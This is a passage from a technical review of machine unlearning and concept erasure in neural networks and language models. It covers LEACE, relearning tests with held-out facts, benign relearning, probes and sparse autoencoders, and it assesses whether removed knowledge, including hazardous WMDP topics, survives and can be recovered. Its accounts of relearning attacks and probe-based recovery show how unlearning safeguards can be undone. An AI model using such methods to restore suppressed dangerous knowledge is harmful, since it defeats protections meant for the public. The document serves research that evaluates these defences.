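### When the encoder can also change

Samanta and colleagues repeated the suppression in 30 antipodal networks while letting the encoder learn as fast as the decoder. The average length of B's column fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023, and restoring the old bias now gave an AUROC of 0.501. They also trained probes, which are small separate predictors, to detect B from the four hidden numbers. The score of a linear probe, which uses only a weighted sum of those numbers, fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

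Most tests no longer detected B, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees still did, with an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. The remaining signal was fragile, and the probe's AUROC fell to 0.502, near chance, when the team added random noise equal to a tenth of the hidden numbers' original size. Before suppression, the same noise had lowered it only to 0.915.

To find out what had weakened B, the team took the 30 networks they had suppressed with a fixed encoder, unfroze the encoder and trained each network further in three separate ways:

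| Further training | Length of B's column | Linear probe | Tree probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| The 15 other outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| The 15 other outputs, with B always 0 | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training the other outputs was enough to shrink B's column by almost 99 percent, even though nothing in that training penalised B's own output. Training on the suppression loss for B alone shrank it by only 12 percent. The explanation is that B appears independently of the other features, so it can't help to predict them and only disturbs their reconstruction. If v is B's column, and the rest of the network stays fixed, the error on the other outputs is

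error(v) = error(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

where σ² is the variance of B's strength, n is the number of outputs, and H describes how much each hidden direction disturbs the other outputs. The cost grows with the square of the column's length, so training shrinks the column in every direction that causes a disturbance. Under these assumptions the shrinkage is exponential. It slows down as the column gets shorter and never quite reaches zero, which fits the faint residue that the tree probe found. Any part of v that doesn't affect the other outputs stays as it was.

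When B was always 0 in the inputs, its column could not change, yet the linear probe's score still fell to 0.702. The other features' columns had moved, which changed the background from which the probe had to distinguish B. A probe's score can therefore fall without the network representing the feature more weakly.

These probe scores also lack an important baseline, an untrained network. The experimenters set the encoder by hand, so a network whose decoder had never learned anything would have had the same hidden numbers and the same probe scores, 0.867 and 0.931. The original training added only the decoder's ability to report B. After the encoder adapted, the networks carried less usable information about B than an untrained one, despite the residue. Samanta and colleagues did not measure relearning, but an adapted network might well take longer to learn B than a fresh one, which would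 make its savings negative.

Networks can also lose features that no one has tried to suppress. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) analyses two-layer networks that learn a feature early in ordinary training and may lose it as training continues.

### What linear concept erasure guarantees

Researchers can edit a network's activations, without retraining it, so that later layers no longer receive a chosen concept. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced the best-known method, least-squares concept erasure, in *LEACE* (2023). It guarantees that no linear predictor can use the edited activations to predict the concept better than a constant guess would. They proved that this holds exactly when every class has the same average activation. If the concept is gender, for example, the average activation over biographies of women must equal the average over biographies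 of men.

The proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a class depends only on that class's average activation. If all classes have the same average activation, the predictor's average output is the same for every class. Under any convex measure of error, a predictor whose output varies around that average does no better on average than one that always outputs it.

Many edits would make the averages equal, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least:

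r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. After LEACE was applied to BERT, an early language model, a linear classifier could predict gender from biographies no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The team also removed part-of-speech information from every layer of larger models. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no visible effect.

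A concept can survive in several ways despite this guarantee. Suppose an activation is always 0 when a concept is absent, and is −1 or +1 equally often when it is present. The activation averages 0 in both cases, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but squaring it reveals the concept every time. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) report that nonlinear predictors can still recover some information about a concept after any of the common linear methods, and after several methods designed to prevent this.

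Stronger erasure also tends to remove more of the information that was meant to be kept. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, combined a version of LEACE with a method meant to match the whole distribution of activations between classes. On the same collection of biographies, a nonlinear predictor's accuracy for gender fell from 99.4 to 55.9 percent, close to the 53.5 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy for occupation also fell, from 80.0 to 65.5 percent.

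The averages can also match overall but differ within subgroups. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to representations of chest X-rays to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which is closely associated with a collapsed lung. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They also note that LEACE's guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the edit and may fail on new images.

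LEACE changes a network's activations but not its weights, so the network still computes the concept, and anyone who can switch off the edit can recover it. Under the definitions used for memories, this is suppression, even if no linear classifier can detect the concept in the edited activations.

### The cost of removing one of two overlapping features

Samanta and colleagues applied LEACE to the 30 antipodal networks. It reduced AUROC for B to 0.502, but the average squared error for A rose from 0.0203 to 0.0440. Suppressing B at the output had left the error for A unchanged. LEACE is not guaranteed to preserve other features, and because A and B share an axis, no linear edit that erased B could have preserved A.

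If the two directions overlap only partly, a linear edit can remove one and keep the other, at a price. Let u and v be the directions of A and B, each of length 1, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. Simply deleting v leaves A with √(1 − ρ²) of its original length. An edit P that keeps A intact (Pu = u) and removes B (Pv = 0) must stretch some other direction by at least

1/√(1 − ρ²)

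To see why, we can write u as ρv + √(1 − ρ²)s, where s is a direction perpendicular to v. The edit removes the part along v, so it has to rebuild all of u from the part along s.

When the directions of A and B are about 26 degrees apart, ρ is 0.9, and deleting B's direction would leave A with only 44 percent of its length. Keeping A whole would require stretching s by a factor of at least 2.29, along with any noise or other features that lie in that direction. At about 8 degrees (ρ = 0.99), the factor is 7.1. If the directions coincide or are exactly opposite, no edit can delete B's direction and keep A whole.

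### Erased clauses that remain visible in the weights

Samanta and colleagues built the feature's direction into the network, but Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied features that small networks had learned. In a typical case, a two-layer network receives 16 true-or-false variables and must output yes if at least one of four clauses holds, such as "x₆, x₁₀, x₁₁ and x₁₅ are all true". After training, some neurons have large positive weights on exactly the variables of one clause, so a researcher can read the clause from the weights.

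The team then tried to make networks forget one clause while still recognising the others. Gradient ascent trains the network to make more errors on the target clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to recognise the clause better, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to reproduce the old one's answers on data without the target clause.

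Gradient ascent and task vectors left the clause almost perfectly visible. On a scale where 0 means the weights point in the same direction as before and 1 means the old and new directions are unrelated, the average change was at most 0.002 for gradient ascent, at most 0.017 for task vectors, and about 1 for distillation.

Kodama and colleagues next trained the altered networks for up to 60 steps and recorded when they again recognised 80 percent of the inputs that satisfied the target clause. The table gives the median number of steps and, where some networks failed, the share that recovered:

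| Method of removal | Trained on the target clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (46 percent recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (83 percent recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 | None recovered | None recovered |

The training data for the other clauses contains no examples of the missing one, so a network that recovers it this way must have kept some information about it. Recovery was even more common when the clauses shared variables, with 83 percent of the gradient-ascent networks and all of the task-vector networks regaining the clause.

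The study has no explicit never-trained reference, but the distilled networks come close because they started from random weights and their training data left out the target. With their 17 steps as the baseline, savings are about 0.59 after gradient ascent and 0.41 after task vectors. These figures are rough because the old network's answers may have contained some information about the missing clause.

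To find out how the clause returned, Kodama and colleagues calculated, for each neuron and clause, the fraction of the weight change during recovery that lay along the same line as the change during erasure. After task-vector erasure and training on other clauses, this fraction averaged between 0.96 and 1.00. For random changes to four to eight weights, it would average only about 0.3 to 0.4. They conclude that recovery tends to restore the original encoding and is not just random drift.

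This measure is weaker evidence than it seems. The variables in a clause all play the same role, so almost any training tends to raise or lower their weights together. This puts erasure and recovery on roughly the same line whatever the cause. The fractions were nearly as high for clauses that nobody had tried to erase. The clause returned without any examples of it and did not return in the distilled networks, which is better evidence that the old encoding had survived.

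Matching a network that never saw the unwanted data can even require a feature that the original network lacks. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove this for a small network that can solve its task with an easy shortcut or a harder rule. The rule works for most of the data but gives the wrong answer for a small group, and they scaled the inputs so that the training signals from these two parts of the data cancel. The network therefore learns only the shortcut. If they remove the small group and retrain, the network relies on the rule instead. Unlearning by training on random labels for the small group does not make the network rely on the rule. If that group makes up 1 percent of the data, the shortcut ends up 49.5 times as strong as the rule. Such a network fails the strongest standard of erasure because it lacks the rule, not because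 it retains something from the removed data.

### How far the results apply to large models

The mathematical results hold for networks of any size. If the average activations are the same with and without a feature, no linear predictor can detect the feature, but a nonlinear one still might. The small networks also show that information can survive when it is absent from the output, when a repair fails, or when a linear probe performs at chance, so none of these results alone proves erasure in a large model.

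The geometry is less likely to carry over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalises from their toy models. Antipodal pairs don't always arise even in small networks. When Samanta and colleagues let autoencoders learn their own encoders, A and B became nearly opposite in 5 percent of runs when they appeared independently, and in 48 percent when they never appeared together.

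*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) treats features in wide networks as nearly perpendicular, with an average squared overlap of about 1 divided by the number of dimensions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine would be about 0.016, and separating one feature from another would require stretching by only about 0.01 percent. But each feature in such a model overlaps slightly with a great many others. Guo and colleagues also assume that features occur independently, while related pieces of knowledge in a language model may overlap much more.

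Independence matters even more for the finding that training on other outputs weakens B. In the autoencoder, B was only noise to the other outputs. Dangerous knowledge of virology overlaps with the biology that a model must still be able to answer questions about, so further training on biology might preserve or strengthen the shared part. Kodama and colleagues' result, in which training on other clauses brought the target back, may be the better guide when the subjects are related.

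Samanta and colleagues tested their bias repair on a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The average probability of the suppressed word rose from 0.0031 to 0.0035, but raising a word's bias always raises its probability, so the increase does not show whether the model had recovered any knowledge. For large models, the evidence has to come from relearning tests and attempts to read or restore their internal features.

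## Relearning tests on unlearned models

A relearning test briefly retrains an unlearned model and measures how much of the lost material comes back. If the training uses the lost material itself, a good score may only mean that the model learned it again. A more informative method trains the model on some of the lost facts and tests it on others. When the first group contains no information about the second, any real gain in knowledge of the second must come from something the model had kept. The same reasoning applies to the shock that revived rats' fear of a chamber, which was too weak to teach that fear to an untrained rat.

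### Testing with held-out facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test on this idea. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if

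I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Someone who inspected the unlearned weights could then only guess which year the model had originally learned.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tried to recover the facts. They used Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, and multiple-choice questions about the years of historical events, general exam subjects and the hazardous topics in WMDP. They divided each set of questions into five groups of 157, applied an unlearning method to all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions.

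They tried three methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on material the model should keep. RMU disrupts the model's activations on unwanted text while preserving them on other text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. To compare them, Deeb and Roger calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

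The recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining, the model's initial training on a huge collection of text, was at least 88 percent for every method that left other abilities largely intact.

The recovery rate slightly overstates how much survived, because a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 70 percent after retraining and the unlearned model scores 62 percent. The recovery rate is 62/70, or 89 percent, but the unlearned model has regained (62 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 82 percent, of the original's advantage over guessing.

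The test depends on the facts being independent. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an earlier team retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked it some questions that those books answer. A model could pass such a test by learning the answers during retraining, even if it had retained nothing from before. To keep the facts independent, Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP to remove questions that tested a skill or relied on the same information as other questions. Independence also lets researchers retrain for longer, because extra training on one group of facts still can't teach the model the other group.

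To make sure the facts were independent of each other, they also made up random birthdays for invented people. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2 percent on the fifth group after training on the other four, which is close to guessing. They then taught a model all the birthdays and applied each unlearning method. The recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35 percent for the other two methods. If the model knew nearly every birthday before unlearning, a recovery rate of 35 percent corresponds to an accuracy only slightly above the never-taught model's.

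So these two methods may have come close to erasing the birthdays, although they failed on facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning, the brief training they used to teach the birthdays, makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one dataset of facts taught this way. Still, researchers who teach a model invented facts and then remove them may overestimate how well the same method would remove knowledge from pretraining.

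Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could find facts they knew were still in the model. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and made the model unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back up to 83 percent.

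A low recovery rate is harder to interpret, because retraining on some facts might not restore the others if the method hid each fact in a different part of the network. The test also doesn't work for capabilities such as coding, because nobody can divide coding into two parts that have nothing in common.

### Recovery from loosely related text

Hu and colleagues found that a model can recover unlearned material after training on text that doesn't contain it. They call this benign relearning. In one experiment, they made a small model, Phi-1.5, forget ten authors from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They then chose one book by each author and retrained the model on some of the removed material, leaving out every question that mentioned those books. The retrained model could often name the missing books. In another experiment, a version of Llama 2 recovered the name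 Hermione Granger after retraining on Harry Potter text that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger".

The success rate exceeded 70 percent after brief unlearning but fell with longer unlearning. In the TOFU experiment, success also dropped after about 40 retraining steps, regardless of the amount of prior unlearning. The book titles are particularly good evidence that the model still stored the information, since it is very unlikely to guess an invented title.

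Hu and colleagues also tested hazardous knowledge from WMDP, retraining models on general background text that contained no direct answers. GPT-4 graded the responses for relevance to the question. A 7-billion-weight model averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 5.2 after retraining. This evidence is weaker because unlearning had reduced at least some responses to near-gibberish, so a model could have raised its relevance grade just by regaining fluent English.

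*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the advantage that text on a related topic had shown in the BLUR benchmark disappeared when every retraining text was given the same number of training steps and judged by its best result. In the earlier comparison, the texts differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a measurement at a fixed point could miss the peak. For Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as passages about Harry.

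They then compared topic with format directly. Using TOFU, they made a model forget the full names of certain authors and retrained it on one of two sets of questions. One set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in much the same words as the lost questions. To measure similarity of format, the team used

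similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer text)

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other. The average similarity to the lost questions was 0.45 for the name questions and 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

The name questions consistently brought back more of the lost names than the questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the name questions restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors never did, even though they contained the names the model was supposed to recover. Unlearning seems to have blocked a type of reply, and training on that type of reply with other authors removed the block.

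TOFU's questions follow unusually rigid templates, which may make format seem more important than it is. But a test that uses only one format could miss facts that another format would recover. Deeb and Roger used multiple-choice questions for both retraining and testing, which may partly explain why they recovered so much.

### Resistance caused by general damage

Relearning can also fail because the unlearning damaged the model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, call forgetting reversible if brief retraining restores roughly the original performance, and irreversible if performance stays low. They count irreversible forgetting as targeted only if performance on everything else stays near its original level.

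In one set of experiments, they sent a 6-billion-weight model 100 successive requests to forget text and carried them out by gradient ascent. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The table gives accuracy on the text to be forgotten, followed by accuracy on the text to be kept:

| Learning rate | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
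| 0.000003 | 78.9 / 65.5 | 16.8 / 14.4 | 80.8 / 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 78.9 / 65.5 | 9.1 / 6.2 | 80.0 / 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9 / 65.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.1 / 1.8 |

At the highest rate, retraining restored almost none of the unwanted text, but the model had also forgotten the text it was meant to keep. In the main results for this model, no method made it permanently forget the unwanted text while keeping its memory of the other text near the original level.

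Retraining can reverse even a complete loss of performance. After six requests to forget mathematical problems, another model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 80.1 percent to 0, and retraining raised it to 77.8 percent. But retraining can teach new material as well as restore suppressed knowledge. In the table, accuracy on the unwanted text ended slightly above where it began, so at least some of that gain was probably new learning.

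Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, offer a way to detect general damage. For a given text, they estimate how sensitive the model's error is to each weight, using the squared slope of the error averaged over samples. If F is the list of these sensitivities, then

change = 100% × ‖F before − F after‖ / ‖F before‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of the list treated as a vector. They calculate this change for the unwanted text, for text on the same subject that the model should keep, and for ordinary text from Wikipedia. The ratio that identifies general damage is

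ρ = change for ordinary text / larger of the other two changes

In an 8-billion-weight Llama model unlearned on WMDP, RMU changed the three by 7.05, 6.04 and 0.24 percent, which gives a ρ of about 0.03. Gradient ascent changed them by 4.17, 6.86 and 15.26 percent, for a ρ of about 2.2. Ataee and Triantafillou call an update globally destructive if ρ is at least 0.75 and ordinary text has changed by more than 1 percent. The 15.26 percent is very uncertain, with a margin of error of 16.1 points. However, the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts each word, rose about a thousandfold, which supports the conclusion that gradient ascent was globally destructive.

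If none of the changes reaches 1.5 percent, they call the update a no-op. They sort the remaining updates by whether the unwanted text changed more than the related text. Then they gave 11 of the unlearned models the same small amount of retraining:

| Effect of unlearning on the model | Number of models | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
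| Change mainly in and around the unwanted subject | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| General damage | 3 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The models that had barely changed regained almost no accuracy because they had lost almost none, and the damaged models regained almost none because they could no longer do much at all. Neither result is good evidence of targeted erasure, although both could be mistaken for resistance to relearning if we looked only at the accuracy regained. RMU, which had done little general damage, regained 27 points.

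Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that TRIAGE can't show that knowledge is gone, because a large change in sensitivity might come from removal, suppression or rerouting. They report that, among the eight models without general damage, those with larger changes in sensitivity on the unwanted text tended to regain more (r = 0.76). But three of the eight had hardly changed and had nothing to regain, which alone would produce much of this correlation.

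### Unequal starting points

Two unlearned models can also regain different amounts because they started from different accuracies. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an addition to an existing unlearning method, meant to resist relearning by changing less dominant patterns in the activations. On computer-security questions, accuracy after relearning rose from 20.2 to 37.2 percent with the existing method alone, and from 25.9 to 31.6 percent with the addition. The gains of 17.0 and 5.7 points make the addition look three times as good, partly because accuracy started higher with it.

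But part of the difference comes from the starting points. Random guessing would score 25 percent on these questions, so a model at 20.2 percent is picking the right answers less often than chance. It could gain 4.8 points by guessing at random, without recovering any knowledge.

Xiao and colleagues therefore saved each model repeatedly during unlearning, ran the relearning test on every saved version, and compared versions with nearly the same accuracy beforehand:

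| Questions | Method | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Existing | 23.6 | 38.9 |
| Computer security | With the addition | 23.9 | 32.6 |
| Biology | Existing | 23.2 | 29.6 |
| Biology | With the addition | 22.8 | 25.4 |

The addition still helped, but less than it appeared to from the raw gains. On computer security, the difference between the gains shrank from 11.3 points to 6.6. The matched models also had similar error on ordinary text, so general damage is unlikely to explain the remaining difference. However, the team had chosen a setting of the new method partly based on accuracy after relearning, which may have made the method look slightly better than it is.

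The 25.4 percent on biology is practically guesswork, so this particular relearning test recovered almost nothing.

### The never-trained baseline

Fast relearning is evidence of storage only if a comparable model that never had the material would learn more slowly. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) could make this comparison in *From Dormant to Deleted* because their image classifiers were small enough to retrain from scratch. They made a classifier forget some unusual pictures of aeroplanes, which lowered its accuracy on them to about 50 percent. Further training on only the pictures it was meant to keep raised that accuracy to nearly 100 percent. A classifier that had never seen the unusual pictures stayed at about 50 percent.

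The removed pictures must therefore have left something behind in the unlearned classifier. The choice of pictures mattered, because a test on only typical pictures would have revealed little about whether the classifier still stored anything from them. With typical pictures, the unlearned classifiers behaved much like the classifier trained without those pictures, probably because a classifier can recognise an ordinary aeroplane it has never seen.

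The baseline matters even more for skills, because a capable model may learn a missing skill quickly. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) compares models that had lost a skill with models that had never been trained on it. In one experiment, gradient ascent removed the ability to keep the king safe in chess. When training resumed without examples of positions in check, the unlearned models reached a competence of 0.81 to 0.91 within 12 steps, while the never-trained models changed by less than 0.03. As with the aeroplanes, the unlearned models recovered something that the resumed training did not teach.

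Other experiments in the same work did supply the missing examples and measured how much faster the altered models learned. One skill was closing rings in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text. Models never trained on this skill needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens (small pieces of text) to learn it as models that had once had it.

Suppose a model that had lost the skill regains it after 10 million tokens. At the lower end of that range, a never-trained model would need 40 million, and the savings formula gives

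S = 1 − 10/40 = 0.75

At the upper end, it would need 110 million, and S would be 0.91. Either value means the earlier training still gave the model a large head start.

For another skill, subject-verb agreement, never-trained models needed only 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens. If the altered model again takes 10 million, the never-trained one would take between 8 and 27 million, so S would lie between −0.25 and 0.63. The same relearning time could therefore mean that much of the head start survived or that there was none, and researchers can distinguish these cases only by measuring how many tokens a never-trained model needs.

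Savings also depend on what counts as relearned. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes tests on speech models that had switched from one language to another. The experimenters retrained the models on the first language, measured accuracy every 100 steps, and estimated when each model reached a threshold, which they describe as arbitrary. If one model learns faster at the start and another catches up later, the choice of threshold can change which model appears to relearn faster. Calculating S at several thresholds would show whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

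### Facts that return during unrelated training

Networks also lose and regain facts when nobody is trying to remove them. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied spurious forgetting, in which a model seems to lose knowledge that it still stores. They trained a small transformer on biographies of invented people, with facts such as each person's home town. They split the possible answers in half, using one half for the people in group A and the other for those in group B. Once the model had learned the facts about both groups, they trained it only on new people whose answers came from group B's half.

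Recall of group A collapsed almost at once. It then partly recovered as the model learned about the new people, although group A never appeared in the training again. Later it declined slowly and did not recover again. A test at the lowest point would have suggested that the facts about group A were gone, but many were still stored in the model, as a test shortly afterwards would have shown.

To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built a simpler network in which every question shares a common component. If α is the strength of that component, the network's internal representation h of an old fact initially changes at the rate

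dh/dt ≈ −α × (average error signal from the new facts)

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all shift in the same way. Suppose the correct answer to a question about group A is Boston, with a score of 5, while the best alternative in A's half scores 3 and the best in B's half scores 2. If the shift adds 4 to every answer in B's half, the best answer there scores 6, and the network wrongly chooses it. But Boston still scores higher than every alternative in its own half, and subtracting the shift makes it the highest-scoring answer overall again.

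The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each representation to a fixed size, so the part specific to each fact shrinks as the shared part grows. This helps at first, when the network's specific predictions about the new people are wrong. Once the network has learned the new people individually, a large shared part interferes, so further training reduces it and the old facts reappear. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the slow decline. When the team subtracted the shared shift from the transformer's answer scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

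Palit and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 2, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights. Recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered as the model learned random facts about invented people. When it learned the manufacturers of real products, recall fell and did not recover. They think this is because the type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the shared shift remains useful. The two sets of facts also differed in other ways, and the team tested only one pretrained model. But in both cases, removing a single dominant direction from each weight matrix's update restored recall of most of the old facts, whereas removing a random direction did not.

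Researchers reported the effect decades ago in much smaller networks. Palit and colleagues cite Hinton and Plaut (1987), Harvey and Stone (1996), and Atkins and Murre (1998) as showing that training on unrelated associations can restore forgotten ones. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone called the effect spontaneous recovery, the term psychologists use for the return of extinguished fears.

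In both animals and networks, behaviour can return without any retraining on what was lost, which is evidence that something remained stored. But the comparison is limited because an animal's brain keeps changing while the experimenter waits, whereas a saved network stays the same. For a model, the nearest equivalent to a month's delay in a rat experiment is a period of training on other material, as in the experiment with aeroplane pictures.

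The causes may also differ. Palit and colleagues cite a 1968 study of human memory in which suppressed associations returned once the interference stopped. Their transformer recovered its old facts while the interfering training continued, and did so because it had finally learned the new ones. Extinction also differs from the transformer's case, because it teaches an animal something new about the same cue, while the transformer was learning about different people.

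A relearning test therefore needs more than one measurement after unrelated training. A measurement during the collapse would underestimate what the model still stores, and a late one could come after the additional training has itself worn away facts that survived the unlearning. Researchers can avoid both errors by starting from a saved copy of the unlearned model, testing it repeatedly throughout the training, and giving a never-trained model the same training.

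## Reading and restoring a model's internal representations

Relearning tests retrain a model, which always leaves some doubt about how much the retraining taught it. Researchers can instead read an unlearned model's activations, change them while it runs, round its weights or slightly alter its inputs. None of these tests teaches the model anything, although some can add outside information in less obvious ways.

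### What a probe can read

Probes, the small predictors that Samanta and colleagues trained to detect a feature in their autoencoders, also work on larger networks. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) applied probes to image classifiers that had unlearned one class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They froze each network up to its last layer and trained a new linear classifier on the activations there, using correctly labelled pictures from all ten classes.

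| Network | Its own accuracy on the forgotten class (percent) | Probe's accuracy on that class (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 |
| Retrained from scratch without the class | 0.0 | 77.4 |

Training on random labels left the network unable to name the class but barely affected the probe. Most of the change was in the last layer, which scores each class by multiplying the activations by that class's weights. For a class to score highly, its weights must point in roughly the same direction as its typical activations. Gao and colleagues found that unlearning turned the forgotten class's weights away from that direction. When they allowed random-label training to change only the last layer, accuracy was still 0 on the forgotten class and 93.4 percent on the others. The activations entering that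 layer were identical to the original network's, so accuracy can fall to 0 without any erasure in the earlier layers.

A probe of the retrained network could identify 77.4 percent of the forgotten class's pictures, even though the network had never seen that class. This is possible because features that a network learns from nine classes also help to distinguish a tenth, and the probe learns the tenth class's name from its own labelled examples. The right baseline for these probes is therefore about 77 percent, not the 10 percent expected from guessing. By that standard, SCRUB, which trains a copy of the network to disagree with the original only on the unwanted pictures, left no extra information about the class for the probe to find.

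In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) ran a similar test with the same type of network, but their baseline was only 45.1 percent. Their networks had some earlier training on other pictures, and their probes may have been weaker. SCRUB again came close to the retrained network, at 46.0 percent, while four other methods scored between 70.2 and 83.4 percent. A score of 70 percent would be far above the baseline in this study but below it in the other. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) treats a linear probe's accuracy as a lower bound on the information in the activations, provided researchers compare it with a suitable null result.

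Another solution is to stop the probe from learning the missing material. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fitted probes only on sequences that followed rules kept during fine-tuning, then tested them on sequences containing a deleted rule. A high score must then come from information in the network. A low score is ambiguous because the network might still represent the deleted rule, but differently from the kept rules.

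### Reading answers from the middle of a language model

A language model's last layer turns the final activations into a score for each possible next word. Only the differences between scores affect the words' probabilities, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5. If moving the activations in some direction raises every score equally, information stored along that direction does not affect the output probabilities.

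Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used this fact to prove that a model can hide information completely without losing it. Let S be the sensitive content, C the text so far, Z the next word and R the final activations. Under their assumptions,

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ) and I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

Here I is mutual information, μ is the part of the activations that varies with S along the chosen direction, N(μ) measures how widely μ is spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise in that direction. The number ε measures how unequally a step in that direction changes the scores. If ε is 0, the output contains no information about S, but the activations still do. Such hiding is therefore possible, but this result doesn't show that any particular unlearning method works this way.

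The team trained a replacement output layer, or probe, at each depth of several unlearned models to look for hidden answers. They used 80 percent of the questions about the unwanted material for training and the rest for testing. On one question, three models gave the wrong year for a stag party described in a news article, but probes a few layers below the output gave the correct year, 2005. The unlearning method RMU had done well against linear probes on multiple-choice biology questions, but it leaked much more when the probes generated free-form answers.

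The results also need a baseline from a model that never trained on the unwanted material. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that such a model scored 33.1 on questions about the unwanted news articles, while a model trained on the articles scored 63.9. A probe that scores 30 on these questions may therefore have recovered nothing. On the TOFU benchmark, the 400 questions cover only 20 invented authors, so a probe trained on some of the questions could also learn facts that help it answer the others.

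### What a sparse autoencoder adds

A probe detects only the property its designers chose. A sparse autoencoder is meant to split activations into separate features that nobody specified in advance. It converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, sets all but a few of them to 0, and learns to rebuild the activation from the rest. Researchers can then check what makes each feature active. To test whether the network uses a feature, they can change it, rebuild the activation and see how the network's output changes.

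But the features a sparse autoencoder finds may not be the network's own. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, despite explaining about 71 percent of the variance. On real activations, autoencoders with partly random features did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the network's behaviour. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that in many settings the usual quality scores were similar for trained transformers and randomly weighted ones. A plausible-looking feature is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything, unless changing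 the feature has a specific effect.

### Restoring a forgotten class

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to test 12 unlearning methods. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled pictures, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. They then applied each method to try to make it forget birds.

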